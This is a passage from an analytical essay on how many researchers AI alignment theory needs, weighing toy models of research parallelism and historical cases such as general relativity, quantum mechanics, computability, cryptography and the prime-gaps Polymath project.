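Suppose superintelligence is three years away. If success can come at any moment, ten paths have a 63 percent chance of producing an answer in time, and eighty are almost certain to. If every path needs ten years of groundwork, neither ten paths nor eighty have any chance. When time is short, Soares's argument therefore counts against a large expansion as much as a small hedge. With 15 years available, the same groundwork model gives one path a 22 percent chance and ten paths a 92 percent chance, so a small group would be well worth funding.

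These chances are far too high for real research, since most paths probably lead nowhere. That is another reason for the field to try many. If one path in ten can work, trying one gives a 10 percent chance of eventual success, and trying twenty gives an 88 percent chance. But if the successful path still takes 30 years, the nineteen extra researchers make success more likely but no sooner.

Soares acknowledges that real paths differ in length and that adding people would probably shorten the wait a little. Researchers disagree about how short the shortest promising path might be, and nobody has a good way to measure that in advance.

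### How many people can work in parallel?

In another of Soares's toy models, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people want to help.

Forty people could finish in 25 years. Four of them would spend the whole time on the long pieces, while the other 36 did five short pieces each. Twenty people would need 50 years, and four thousand would still need 25 because the long pieces take that long. So the field needs about forty people if the deadline is 26 years away, but no number of people is enough if it is 24 years away.

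This minimum scale is real, but it comes from the deadline. Up to forty people, doubling the staff halves the time the work takes. Beyond forty, extra people don't make it faster. A funder who knew the deadline was 26 years away would care enormously about getting from 35 people to 40, and not at all about getting from 40 to 80.

Soares thinks that work on new concepts is mostly serial, while the study of how existing models behave is easier to divide. If hundreds of experimentalists are already doing the divisible part, the model implies that four theorists could do the rest, provided they start early enough. It also implies that a few theorists who start 25 years before the deadline would be more useful than a thousand who start 20 years before it. In practice, theorists would need colleagues to check their work and replacements when someone left, so a sensible number would be higher than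 four.

One reply to Soares was even more pessimistic about timing. Its author argued that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to become normal science, because the founders' ideas first attract young followers, and only a later generation produces serious criticism or finds common ground between the founders. The author thought that alignment was perhaps 10 to 15 years old, and so needed at least another 25 to 35 years to reach even modest maturity. Even 25 more years is well past the date when Irving expects superintelligence. The author listed no fields to support the estimate of 30 to 40 years, so it is an informed impression. If it is right, though, alignment lacks a generation of students and critics, and tripling the staff of one organisation wouldn't provide that quickly.

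Other replies were more hopeful. Later researchers can read about failed approaches in an afternoon instead of spending years on them, so even rival programmes help newcomers choose a better starting point. The benefit would appear as a third person getting further in five years than either established leader did, rather than as synergy between the two leaders.

### How good is the evidence against stacking?

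Soares's list of researchers has a selection problem. People become known as visionaries in alignment partly by starting their own programmes. Someone equally talented who joined Christiano and doubled the speed of his programme would probably appear on the list as a collaborator, if at all. So it isn't surprising that the five people on the list each had a different programme.

His failed attempts to combine researchers are better evidence, because he was trying to get the opposite result. But the failures may have more to do with management than with alignment. Leading a group of independent theorists takes skill, and most people do it badly the first time. Incentives matter too, since reviewers in established academic fields expect authors to build on earlier work, whereas alignment researchers who publish on forums can get attention by inventing their own formalism. Some theorists might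 build on each other's work if their employers and readers rewarded it.

Resolution doesn't need its research programmes to stack in Soares's sense. Its directors can follow separate paths, as long as their partial results sometimes fit together. Resolution disagrees more sharply with his claim that the leading programmes had no synergy at all, because it expects some, for example between learning theory and game theory. Soares will have been too pessimistic if its teams produce results that neither area could have produced alone. If they instead produce five good but unconnected programmes, the large organisation will have gained variety and cheaper security, but little speed.

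### Does the field need different people?

In a 2024 postmortem on the field, Wentworth argued that alignment research had grown mainly on easy problems. He compared its researchers to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Easier problems attract more newcomers because the people working on them have results to show, while those who tackle the hardest problems often get stuck. The field can therefore expand for years without putting many more people on the problems that Wentworth thinks will decide whether humanity survives.

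*PSA* observes that few safety researchers work directly on aligning superintelligence. This is consistent with Wentworth's explanation but doesn't establish it, because many people chose policy or testing on purpose and think that work is more urgent. *PSA* says it is neutral about whether the present division of labour is good or bad.

If Wentworth is right, total headcount is a poor measure of the field's size. If two in every hundred new researchers took up the hardest problems, adding 400 people would add eight of the kind Wentworth wants. At ARC's midpoint cost of $350,000 per researcher, the 400 would cost $140 million a year, while hiring the eight directly would cost $2.8 million. The field could still need a minimum number of suitable people, but a small funder with good judgement might come closer to that number than a large funder without it.

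Those eight people are hard to identify. A theorist who makes no visible progress for three years may be working on the right problem or may be stuck, and few people can tell which. A funder who can't tell may have to support many more than eight theorists to include them.

Researchers also disagree about which problems are both hard and important. Aschenbrenner shared Wentworth's view that hardly anyone was tackling the core of alignment, but he put much of the blame on theory that had little contact with real models. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, and he expected the same of alignment. He wanted the world's best machine learning researchers to join billion-dollar projects. A funder who accepted his case for scale would spend very little of the money on worst-case theory.

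His complaint about numbers is out of date, at least for experimental work. In 2023 he counted about seven people on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, whereas Arb Research's later review estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents were working on iterative alignment across the field. Irving told Reed that safety researchers at AI companies now face diminishing returns and that many of them should move to governments or nonprofits, though he thought it would probably be bad if they all left for government at once. Irving's advice is about the effect of one more person moving. An experimentalist on a team of hundreds may be easy to replace, and could make a much larger difference in a group of five if they can do the work that group needs.

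## How many people founded new theories in mathematics and physics?

Several theories had only a few founders, and people who defend small groups of theorists can cite these theories as examples. To judge these cases, we need to count both the core (the people whose results became the theory) and the field (the researchers around them who supplied material and could check and use the results). Both counts matter because three people with a thousand colleagues are in a very different position from three people who make up the whole field.

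### General relativity

In Newton's theory, the Sun's gravity acts on the Earth instantly. Under Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, from 1905, nothing can travel faster than light. In 1907 Einstein, who was still examining patents in Bern, began looking for a theory of gravity that obeyed this limit. He started from the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and that a falling body follows the straightest path through them. He still lacked the field equations, which determine how much curvature a given amount of matter produces.

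Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, but Einstein needed help to use it. He turned to Marcel Grossmann, a geometer in Zurich. The two had met as students in an entering class of 11. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, describes the theory they published in 1913 as complete except for the correct field equations.

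*History* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) credits five other little-known colleagues. One was the engineer Michele Besso. In 1913 he and Einstein checked whether the new theory explained the part of the drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not, which was 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They got only 18. In November 1915 Einstein repeated the calculation with better equations and got 43. Besso had also warned him in August 1913 that the old equations failed in a rotating reference frame, but Einstein took two years to accept this. The other four were Friedrich Kottler, who extended some of the mathematics to curved spacetime; Gunnar Nordström, who devised a rival theory; Adriaan Fokker, who helped Einstein compare the two theories; and Erwin Freundlich, who supplied astronomical data.

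Einstein and Grossmann came close to the equations of general relativity early. In Physics Today (2015), Janssen and Renn reproduce a page of Einstein's notes from 1912–13, with Grossmann's name at the top. It already contains the field equations that Einstein published in the first of his four papers of November 1915 and then corrected twice that month. He had rejected them at first because he treated a choice of coordinates, which should be a matter of convenience, as part of the theory. It took him about three years to recognize this mistake. Besso had spotted a serious problem within months, but Einstein hadn't listened, so it isn't obvious that ten more collaborators would have helped him find the right equations sooner.

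The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and presented his own field equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final version. But page proofs of Hilbert's paper, which surfaced in the 1990s, show that his theory was still closer to Einstein's 1913 theory than to the final one. So the core was two people, or three if Hilbert is counted, and five others helped.

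The field was much larger. *Physics in 1900* (Wróblewski, 2000) combines two historical estimates to put the number of academic physicists in 1900 at about 1,100. Two biographical dictionaries include 184 and 194 physicists from that year, so about one in six did work that later generations remembered, though that share may partly reflect how many entries a dictionary has room for. *Physics 1909* (Wróblewski, 2010) counts 1,595 authors in a leading index of physics papers. Only 366 of the 2,159 papers were theoretical, which suggests a few hundred theorists at most. Very few of them cared about relativity. J. J. Thomson, who had discovered the electron, spent much of his 1909 address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on the ether, which Einstein had proposed to abandon, and did not mention Einstein.

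None of Einstein's funders set out to pay for a theory of gravity. The patent office paid his salary, and then universities in Zurich and Prague did. Max Planck and Walther Nernst later recruited him to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin, mainly for what he could contribute to quantum physics. According to the *Chronology* in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, a donor named L. Koppel pledged 6,000 marks a year for twelve years, which doubled Einstein's salary there. Einstein completed general relativity in Berlin, although the city's leading scientists had shown no interest in the 1913 version.

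General relativity comes up in arguments about alignment because Einstein developed it with so little data. In the replies to *PSA*, one commenter claimed that every major branch of science since the eighteenth century grew by trial and error, guided by a narrow understanding. Another offered general relativity as the central counterexample, arguing that Einstein explained Mercury's orbit only after he had finished the theoretical work. The first commenter accepted it as an exception. But Einstein had hoped to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907, and he tested his 1913 theory against it. He needed very little data, but he did have a measurement that a wrong theory would probably fail to match.

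### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics had a larger core, and its members are much harder to identify. Physicists were trying to explain how atoms absorb and emit light. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and emit light when they jump from one to another. Even after Arnold Sommerfeld and others had refined the model, it could not accurately reproduce the light from anything heavier than ionised helium, according to the American Institute of Physics. The mathematician John von Neumann later called the quantum theory of those years a collection of "essentially different, independent, heterogeneous and partially contradictory fragments". That description also seems to fit alignment theory today, though the physicists, unlike alignment researchers, had many precise measurements to explain.

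In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on orbits, which nobody could observe. He calculated instead with tables of numbers that describe an atom's transitions between energy levels. Max Born recognised these tables as matrices, which mathematicians already knew how to multiply. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, and Born and Pascual Jordan found that an electron's position q and momentum p obey the rule

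pq − qp = h/2πi,

where h is Planck's constant and i is the square root of −1. Paul Dirac, a student in Cambridge, developed his own version of the theory. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) credits this "matrix mechanics" essentially to these four people.

Early in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that looked completely different, in which an equation describes the electron as a wave. The two theories turned out to be mathematically equivalent. The Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The development of quantum mechanics 1925–1927* credits the complete proof to Jordan and Dirac in December 1926, after preparatory work by Schrödinger in March, Wolfgang Pauli in April and Carl Eckart in June. Five people contributed to this one result within ten months. Physicists could now write down the equation for almost any atom or molecule and try to solve it. *One Hundred Years of Quantum Physics* describes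 the foundations as essentially complete by 1928.

Adding Schrödinger, Pauli and Bohr brings the core to seven, but historians often count more. Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, describes a revolution with "several dozen actors" in several centres, and argues that the usual line between founding a theory and applying it is artificial. For example, Born was trying to describe collisions between particles when he proposed that Schrödinger's wave gives the probability of finding an electron in a particular place. A count of only the people trying to settle the foundations might have left him out.

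Kojevnikov's *Knabenphysik* gives a still larger number, attributing the theory to an informal network of about 200 postdoctoral and graduate students centred on Copenhagen. According to a talk abstract from the University of British Columbia's chemistry department, scientists published more than 200 papers on quantum mechanics in the 18 months after Heisenberg's first one. Most of these scientists were under 30 and had no permanent post. The numbers four, seven, several dozen and 200 are all defensible, but they count different groups. Four people were enough to write down the first version of the theory, and the larger numbers include people who interpreted it, extended it or showed that it worked.

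Nobody managed these people as a team. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022) describes a large collective enterprise with little coordination, in which people pursued conflicting agendas and no single centre could have accommodated them all. They still exchanged ideas quickly. A journal could publish a paper two to three months after submission, and another physicist might cite it in a new paper a month later. At that pace, 18 months allowed about five rounds of published replies, and physicists also exchanged letters and unpublished proofs. Resolution's founders want theorists in one place partly because separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. The quantum physicists avoided much of this problem because journals published quickly and young researchers kept moving between groups.

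Many funders paid for those moves and for the posts people left and took up. German governments kept professors' salaries roughly in line with inflation after the First World War, and a new emergency fund replaced some of the lost research money. The International Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, paid for fellowships abroad, including Heisenberg's stay in Copenhagen. Berlin also had a physics institute, which Einstein at first ran from his apartment. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science calls it an early attempt at a dedicated institute for quantum physics. But the breakthrough came from Göttingen. Planck and Nernst had hired Einstein with quantum physics in mind, but he rejected the result.

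### Computability

The founders of computability theory needed no laboratory data. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement follows from the rules of logic. Exhibiting such a procedure would show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of "mechanical procedure", which nobody had at the time.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula and proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about arithmetic. He used this to show that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that covers basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In 1936 Alonzo Church, at Princeton, proposed a definition of calculable functions and proved that no procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted exists. Alan Turing, who had heard about the problem in lectures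 at Cambridge the year before, reached the same answer independently. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules, and argued that it could calculate anything a person could by following instructions.

A modern version of Turing's argument takes only a few steps. Suppose a program H could always predict whether another program will eventually stop. We could then write a program D that uses H to predict what a given program will do when it receives its own text as input. If H predicts that the program will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it will run forever, D stops. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H can't exist.

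This argument became a standard way to prove that no algorithm solves a problem. A researcher shows that such an algorithm could be used to build the impossible program H. The definition was convincing because several people had reached it in different ways. Gödel had doubted Church's first proposal, but Turing showed that his own machines could calculate exactly the functions that Church's definition allowed. If alignment theorists disagree about whether a definition is right, they could check whether different approaches lead to it.

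The core founders of computability theory were Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. Four others bring the total to seven: Church's students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser; Jacques Herbrand, who suggested part of one definition; and Emil Post, who independently described something very like Turing's machine. Universities paid most of them to teach and study, and King's College, Cambridge, gave Turing a fellowship. Gödel had no salaried post when he published his theorems.

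Logicians were only starting to organise when Church's and Turing's papers appeared in 1936. Ducasse and Curry's *Early history of the Association for Symbolic Logic* traces the association to a conversation between two philosophers at Brown University in early 1934. CBMS's *Association for Symbolic Logic* dates its founding to 1936 and describes its first members as mainly mathematicians and philosophers. Ducasse's (1936) *List of Officers and Members of the Association for Symbolic Logic* fills four journal pages, which at 40 to 60 names a page would be roughly 160 to 240 people. This crude guess leaves out logicians who didn't join, but it suggests a field of hundreds. That makes computability the closest of these cases to a small field, though its founders could also use the work of a much larger community of mathematicians.

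### Information theory

Claude Shannon comes closest to founding a theory alone. Engineers at telephone companies wanted to know how fast they could send messages through a noisy line without too many errors. Suppose the line flips 11 percent of the bits, the zeros and ones that make up a message. The sender can send every bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. This reduces the error rate to 3.4 percent but triples the length of the message. Sending every bit five times reduces the error rate to 1.1 percent. With this method, the sender can make errors as rare as desired, but only by sending messages ever more slowly.

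In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon proved that this sacrifice is unnecessary. He measured information by entropy, the average uncertainty that a message removes. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss that comes up heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is less surprising on average. The line that flips 11 percent of its bits has a capacity of 1 − H(0.11), which is almost exactly half a bit of information per bit sent. Shannon showed that at any rate below this capacity, some way of encoding long messages makes errors as rare as the sender likes, and that no encoding can do this at rates above it.

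Shannon proved that good codes exist without giving a practical one. Engineers could still work from his result by comparing any code they invented with a known limit. They did not find practical codes that came close to that limit until the 1990s.

Shannon had been thinking about the problem since at least 1939, so the theory took him about nine years, alongside other work. He could start from papers that Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had written in the 1920s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Shannon worked there from 1941, so telephone customers ultimately paid for his research. Bell Labs employed thousands of people, and many more engineers worked on communication elsewhere. Shannon credited Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan with independently finding formulas similar to one of his. They didn't produce the whole theory, but their work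 suggests that other researchers were close to it.

### Modern cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by meeting or sending a courier. This was impractical for large computer networks, where strangers may need to communicate. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, found a partial solution in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a much better one in 1976.

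Their method uses very large numbers, but small ones show the idea. Alice and Bob publicly agree on 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends her the remainder, 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23. Both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 8 and 19 still has to work out one of the secret powers. That is easy with 23, but Diffie and Hellman knew no practical way to do it with a prime number hundreds of digits long.

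In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a scheme for encrypting and signing messages. But it could still leak information about a message. If an eavesdropper knows that Alice is sending either "buy" or "sell", they can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, defined an encrypted message as secure if an eavesdropper with limited computing power can learn nothing from it that they couldn't have worked out without it. They then built a scheme that adds randomness, so that the same word looks different each time it is encrypted. They proved that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believed to be hard.

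Cryptographers still define the goal, build a scheme and prove that breaking it would be at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. The core group of founders was eight people, most of them students or academics. The National Science Foundation helped fund the Diffie–Hellman work and that of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and the US Navy also supported the latter. Few academics studied cryptography in 1976, but hundreds of people worked in theoretical computer science, which had grown out of Turing's and Church's work and already had methods for comparing the difficulty of problems.

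RESI takes this history as its model. Its founders argue that a new field can lay its foundations quickly when suitable people work together on well-chosen questions. They think cryptographers did this more than once, and they hope to recreate those conditions with help from AI tools. Goldwasser, one of RESI's founders, was part of the original core and knows firsthand how that work was done.

The history supports RESI's further claim that definitions and constructions develop together. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman proposed a way to play poker by exchanging encrypted cards, but Richard Lipton noticed that the encryption leaked a little information about each card. Goldwasser and Micali's definition grew partly out of this failure. A group that insisted on a perfect definition before building anything might have missed the problem.

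The analogy is less encouraging about time. Cryptographers took six years to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to Goldwasser and Micali's definition. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, came three years later. At the same pace, starting from 2026, RESI would have a definition in 2032 and its next big invention in 2035, well after Irving's central guess for superintelligence. RESI answers that partial results can inform current systems along the way.

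Cryptographers also had an easier goal. They wanted to keep a message secret, and once someone found a leak, everyone could agree that the scheme had failed. Alignment theorists have no comparably simple description of success. RESI may still be right that good definitions can last. A large enough quantum computer would break the schemes of 1976 and 1977, but cryptographers designing replacements still use definitions descended from Goldwasser and Micali's.

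### Small cores inside larger fields

The table lists the five cases. The numbers of physicists come from historians, while the field sizes for the other three theories are rough estimates.

| Theory | Core | Field | Years to a usable framework | Material at hand | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 2, or 3 with Hilbert | About 1,100 to 1,600 physicists | 8 (1907–1915) | Curved geometry, special relativity, Mercury's orbit | Patent office, universities, Prussian Academy and a donor |
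| Quantum mechanics | 4 to 7, or several dozen | About 200 in the Copenhagen network, within a larger physics community | 2 (1925–1927), after 25 years of partial theories | Measurements of light from atoms, matrices, wave equations | Governments, universities, Rockefeller fellowships |
| Computability | 3, or 7 with close contributors | Perhaps a few hundred logicians | 5 (1931–1936), or 8 from Hilbert and Ackermann's question | Formal logic | Universities and a college fellowship |
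| Information theory | 1 | Thousands of communications engineers | 9 (1939–1948) | Probability theory, earlier work at Bell Labs | AT&T |
| Modern cryptography | 8 | Hundreds of theoretical computer scientists | 6 to 9 (1976 to 1982–1985) | Number theory, complexity theory | Universities, US government grants |

By the narrower counts, every core had fewer than ten people, so ten theorists funded as a hedge are not obviously too few to found a theory. The cases are good evidence that a theory can have a small core, but because every core worked within a field of hundreds or more, they are much weaker evidence that the whole field can be small.

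One objection is that this comparison defines the field broadly for physics and narrowly for alignment. Most of the 1,600 physics authors counted for 1909 never worked on gravity. Just before the First World War, Einstein, Grossmann, Nordström, Max Abraham, Gustav Mie and few others were trying to reconcile gravity with relativity. That is a smaller group than the alignment theorists, who number at least 20 by a similarly narrow count. If the alignment count also included researchers in neighbouring fields, such as complexity theory and machine learning, it would be large too.

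I think the objection is right that few people founded these theories, but it leaves out the work already done in neighbouring fields. Einstein and Grossmann could use existing geometry of curved spaces and existing measurements of Mercury's orbit. Diffie and Hellman could draw on centuries of number theory. These theories needed few new people partly because many earlier researchers had done useful work without knowing what it would be used for. Alignment theorists can borrow mathematics too, but a large neighbouring field helps them only if it has produced what they need.

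A research field is also useful after a discovery has been made. Between 1970 and 1974, three people at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, found the main ideas of public-key cryptography before Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group did. Three people were enough for the discovery, but GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, so outside researchers could not build on it. The new way of working came from the later groups, who published their results.

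General relativity was developed without such secrecy, yet it spent decades on the margins of physics. Blum, Lalli and Renn write in *The Reinvention of General Relativity* that its further implications remained largely unexplored until the mid-1950s, while most theorists worked on quantum mechanics and nuclear physics. They attribute its revival partly to physicists recognising its untapped potential and partly to a deliberate effort to build a community out of scattered researchers. By the time astronomers discovered quasars in the early 1960s, more people had been developing the theory's mathematics, so many of the tools to interpret quasars were ready. Einstein and a few friends found the theory in eight years, but it took about another forty to become a thriving field of research.

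## How far do those historical cases support small alignment groups?

People remember the founders of general relativity, computability and the other theories because they succeeded. These cases show that a small group can found a theory. Estimating how often such groups succeed would also require counting the ones that tried and failed, most of which left little trace.

### Counting only the successes

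Most theorists have worked alone or in small groups, so most breakthroughs would come from individuals and small groups even if group size made no difference. Suppose a science has 10,000 theorists, with 9,500 in groups of five and 500 in large teams, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of making a breakthrough over a career, whatever the size of their group. On average, they would make ten breakthroughs, 9.5 of them in small groups, because small groups contain 95 percent of the theorists.

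But those 9,500 theorists form 1,900 groups, which make 9.5 breakthroughs between them, so each group has about a 0.5 percent chance of making one. A funder deciding whether to pay for a small group needs to know that chance, but can learn only something like the 95 percent figure from a list of famous discoveries.

Small groups would fill most of the list even if they were much less productive than the remaining theorists. In the table, the share of theorists in small groups stays at 95 percent, while the productivity of the rest varies.

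| Breakthroughs per theorist in large teams, relative to small groups | Share of breakthroughs from small groups | Chance that five random breakthroughs all came from small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 77% |
| 5 times as many | 79% | 31% |
| 10 times as many | 66% | 12% |
| 19 times as many | 50% | 3% |

Five small cores in a row are about six times as likely if team size makes no difference as they are if large teams are ten times as productive. But this isn't useful evidence, because the five theories weren't chosen at random. People cite general relativity and information theory because one or two people did most of the work, and anyone who looks for small cores will find five. There were also hardly any large teams of theorists in 1905 or 1936, so small groups would have made almost all the breakthroughs even if large teams were more productive.

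A better method is to pick a problem and count everyone who worked on it. Before the First World War, Einstein with Grossmann, Nordström, Abraham and Mie made four separate attempts to reconcile gravity with relativity, and one succeeded. This 25 percent success rate is also biased, because choosing a problem that somebody solved guarantees at least one success.

Einstein's later career belongs among the failures. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he looked for a unified field theory that would describe gravity and electromagnetism as parts of a single geometry. He had advantages he had lacked in the patent office, including fame, a secure post and a series of mathematically able assistants. He tried one set of equations after another, and none of them worked. Any count of small-group attempts that includes his work on general relativity must also include his unified field theory.

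This doesn't mean that Einstein's group was too small. His theory left out the nuclear forces, which physicists did not yet understand. Many more theorists have since spent decades trying to unite gravity with the other forces, and they haven't agreed on a theory either.

### A theorem that took about a hundred mathematicians

Other problems do take a lot of people, such as the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups. Each one belongs to one of three broad classes or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

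Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, put it at 5,000 to 10,000 pages by several hundred contributors. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* recounts that Gorenstein called the project the "Thirty Years' War" and dated its start to a lecture in 1954. Mathematicians declared the theorem proved in 1981, but the proof still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004.

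If 100 mathematicians spent an average of ten years each on the proof, it took 1,000 person-years, and ten people would have needed a century. A later project gives a rough check on this guess. In 1982 Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, with a few colleagues, set out to write a simpler, complete proof in one place. By 2018 they had published seven of a planned twelve volumes. They had other work to do, but they had an existing proof to follow.

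Much of the benefit came only when the list of finite simple groups was complete. MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reproduces Aschbacher's view that almost all the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 have been solved. Mathematicians typically solve such a problem by reducing it to a question about simple groups and then checking the list. If the list were incomplete, a missing group could break the argument. This resembles the S-shaped success curve, on which the early work achieves little by itself.

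Even so, small teams made some of the main advances. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that every finite simple group that isn't cyclic has an even number of elements. Their theorem was valuable by itself, and it persuaded other mathematicians that the full classification might be possible. Nobody had an overall strategy until the 1970s, so nobody could have divided the proof among a large team in 1954. The classification is good evidence that a problem can need many researchers across a field, but much weaker evidence that they need to work as one large team.

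In October 2026 Axiom, an AI mathematics company, released a fully computer-checked version of the proof. Its staff produced it by directing dozens of AI agents for 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a flaw in one published argument and had to take another route. The agents were following the human proof, so their speed isn't evidence that a small team could have discovered it.

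### Prime gaps, and when a group can help

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved a result that a group then developed further. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Before then, nobody had proved this for 2 or for any other fixed number. Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70,000,000.

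Zhang's argument uses patterns of numbers called admissible tuples. If you add any whole number to each entry of (0, 2, 4), one of the results is divisible by 3, so all three can be prime only when they are 3, 5 and 7. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible because no prime always divides one of the results. Zhang proved that any admissible pattern with 3,500,000 entries can be shifted in infinitely many ways so that at least two entries are prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern, and Zhang had a pattern less than 70,000,000 wide.

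Other mathematicians could therefore improve the bound by finding narrower patterns or by showing that fewer entries were enough. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes how they organised this work online. Polymath is the shared pseudonym of mathematicians who solve problems together in public. Perhaps one or two dozen active participants split into five loosely connected groups. When one group improved an estimate of how evenly primes are spread, another used it to reduce the number of entries needed, and a third looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. After three months, they needed only 632 entries, and the bound was 4,680.

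Then James Maynard, who had deliberately stayed out of the project, returned to an idea he had been unable to finish several months earlier. He found a simpler method that lowered the bound to 600 without the hardest part of Zhang's proof. Terence Tao, a leading participant, was reaching similar conclusions independently. Maynard joined the project for a second phase, which lowered the bound to 246. The group therefore made rapid progress twice, each time by developing a method that someone had found alone.

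Maynard thought the collaboration went smoothly partly because the problem had clear goals and could be divided into modules. The participants could also measure their progress by a single number. Several other Polymath projects began with promising ideas and as much enthusiasm, but their participants met obstacles they couldn't overcome, and participation fell below what Polymath calls "critical mass". We know about these failures only because the projects were public. One of the stalled projects still produced ideas that other researchers used in a later paper.

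The bound of 246 stood for twelve years. In August 2026 Julia Stadlmann announced a bound of 240, found without AI. theHigherGeometer (2026) explained on a social network for mathematicians that the improvement was small because the new technique was the main point. Within days, Axiom used her work to reach 212, Anthropic announced 188 and OpenAI announced 186. Weijie Su, who obtained OpenAI's result, told the journalist 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that 186 was not a major mathematical breakthrough. Su thought Zhang's achievement mattered far more than its number, because Zhang was the first to prove that a bound existed at all.

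In alignment theory, a first guarantee might be similarly valuable even if it were far too weak to use. Suppose a theorist proved that some realistic way of training neural networks produces unsafe behaviour less than 40 percent of the time. No company should rely on that guarantee, but a larger group could try to lower the figure, and everyone would know whether it was succeeding. Before such a result exists, it is much less clear what twenty extra people should work on.

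### Is general relativity an exception?

Zhang and Maynard worked in mathematics, which doesn't require experiments. In the replies to *PSA*, people argued about whether theory can lead research on physical systems. The commenter who accepted general relativity as an exception maintained that 99 percent of more than a hundred branches of science had developed through trial and error.

The 99 percent figure is one person's impression, and it has the same weakness as the 95 percent in the example about theorists. If nearly all scientists work by trial and error, nearly all branches of science will grow that way, even if theory works just as well when people try it.

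Another commenter proposed a better test, which is to consider whether people could still have built the technology if experiments had been extremely expensive, and then whether they could have built it if theory had been. The commenter thought that governments could still have built atomic bombs and stealth aircraft with very few experiments, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have been enough without theory. The commenter argued that a stealth aircraft's calculated shape reduces its radar signal by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while special materials reduce it by a factor of only about ten.

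The first commenter disputed both examples. Physicists designing a bomb had to measure how readily uranium nuclei absorb neutrons and how many neutrons each fission releases, because they couldn't calculate either from first principles. Someone else replied that the physicists already understood chain reactions well enough to know what to measure, and had invented control rods before any reactor became self-sustaining. On this account, the physicists needed theory and experiment for different purposes. That is a reasonable description of the bomb, but it doesn't help a theorist who has nothing to measure.

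Older technologies fit the trial-and-error view better. People built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics explained them, and canned food about fifty years before germ theory. A defender of theory answered that understanding lets people get something right on the first attempt. An inventor who doesn't know about germs might ruin many cans before thinking of boiling one.

History can't settle whether alignment research should rely on theory or experiments, because no earlier field had to get its most dangerous experiment right the first time. Work on explosives continued after an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. One commenter conceded that theory without tests has a poor record, but argued that testing alignment methods on a real superintelligence means building the thing that might kill everyone. The commenter would rather do work that probably fails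 than work that is fatal. The reply was that experiments on weaker systems may carry over, and that they may be the only realistic option because nobody can delay superintelligence forever.

### How alignment differs from physics and mathematics

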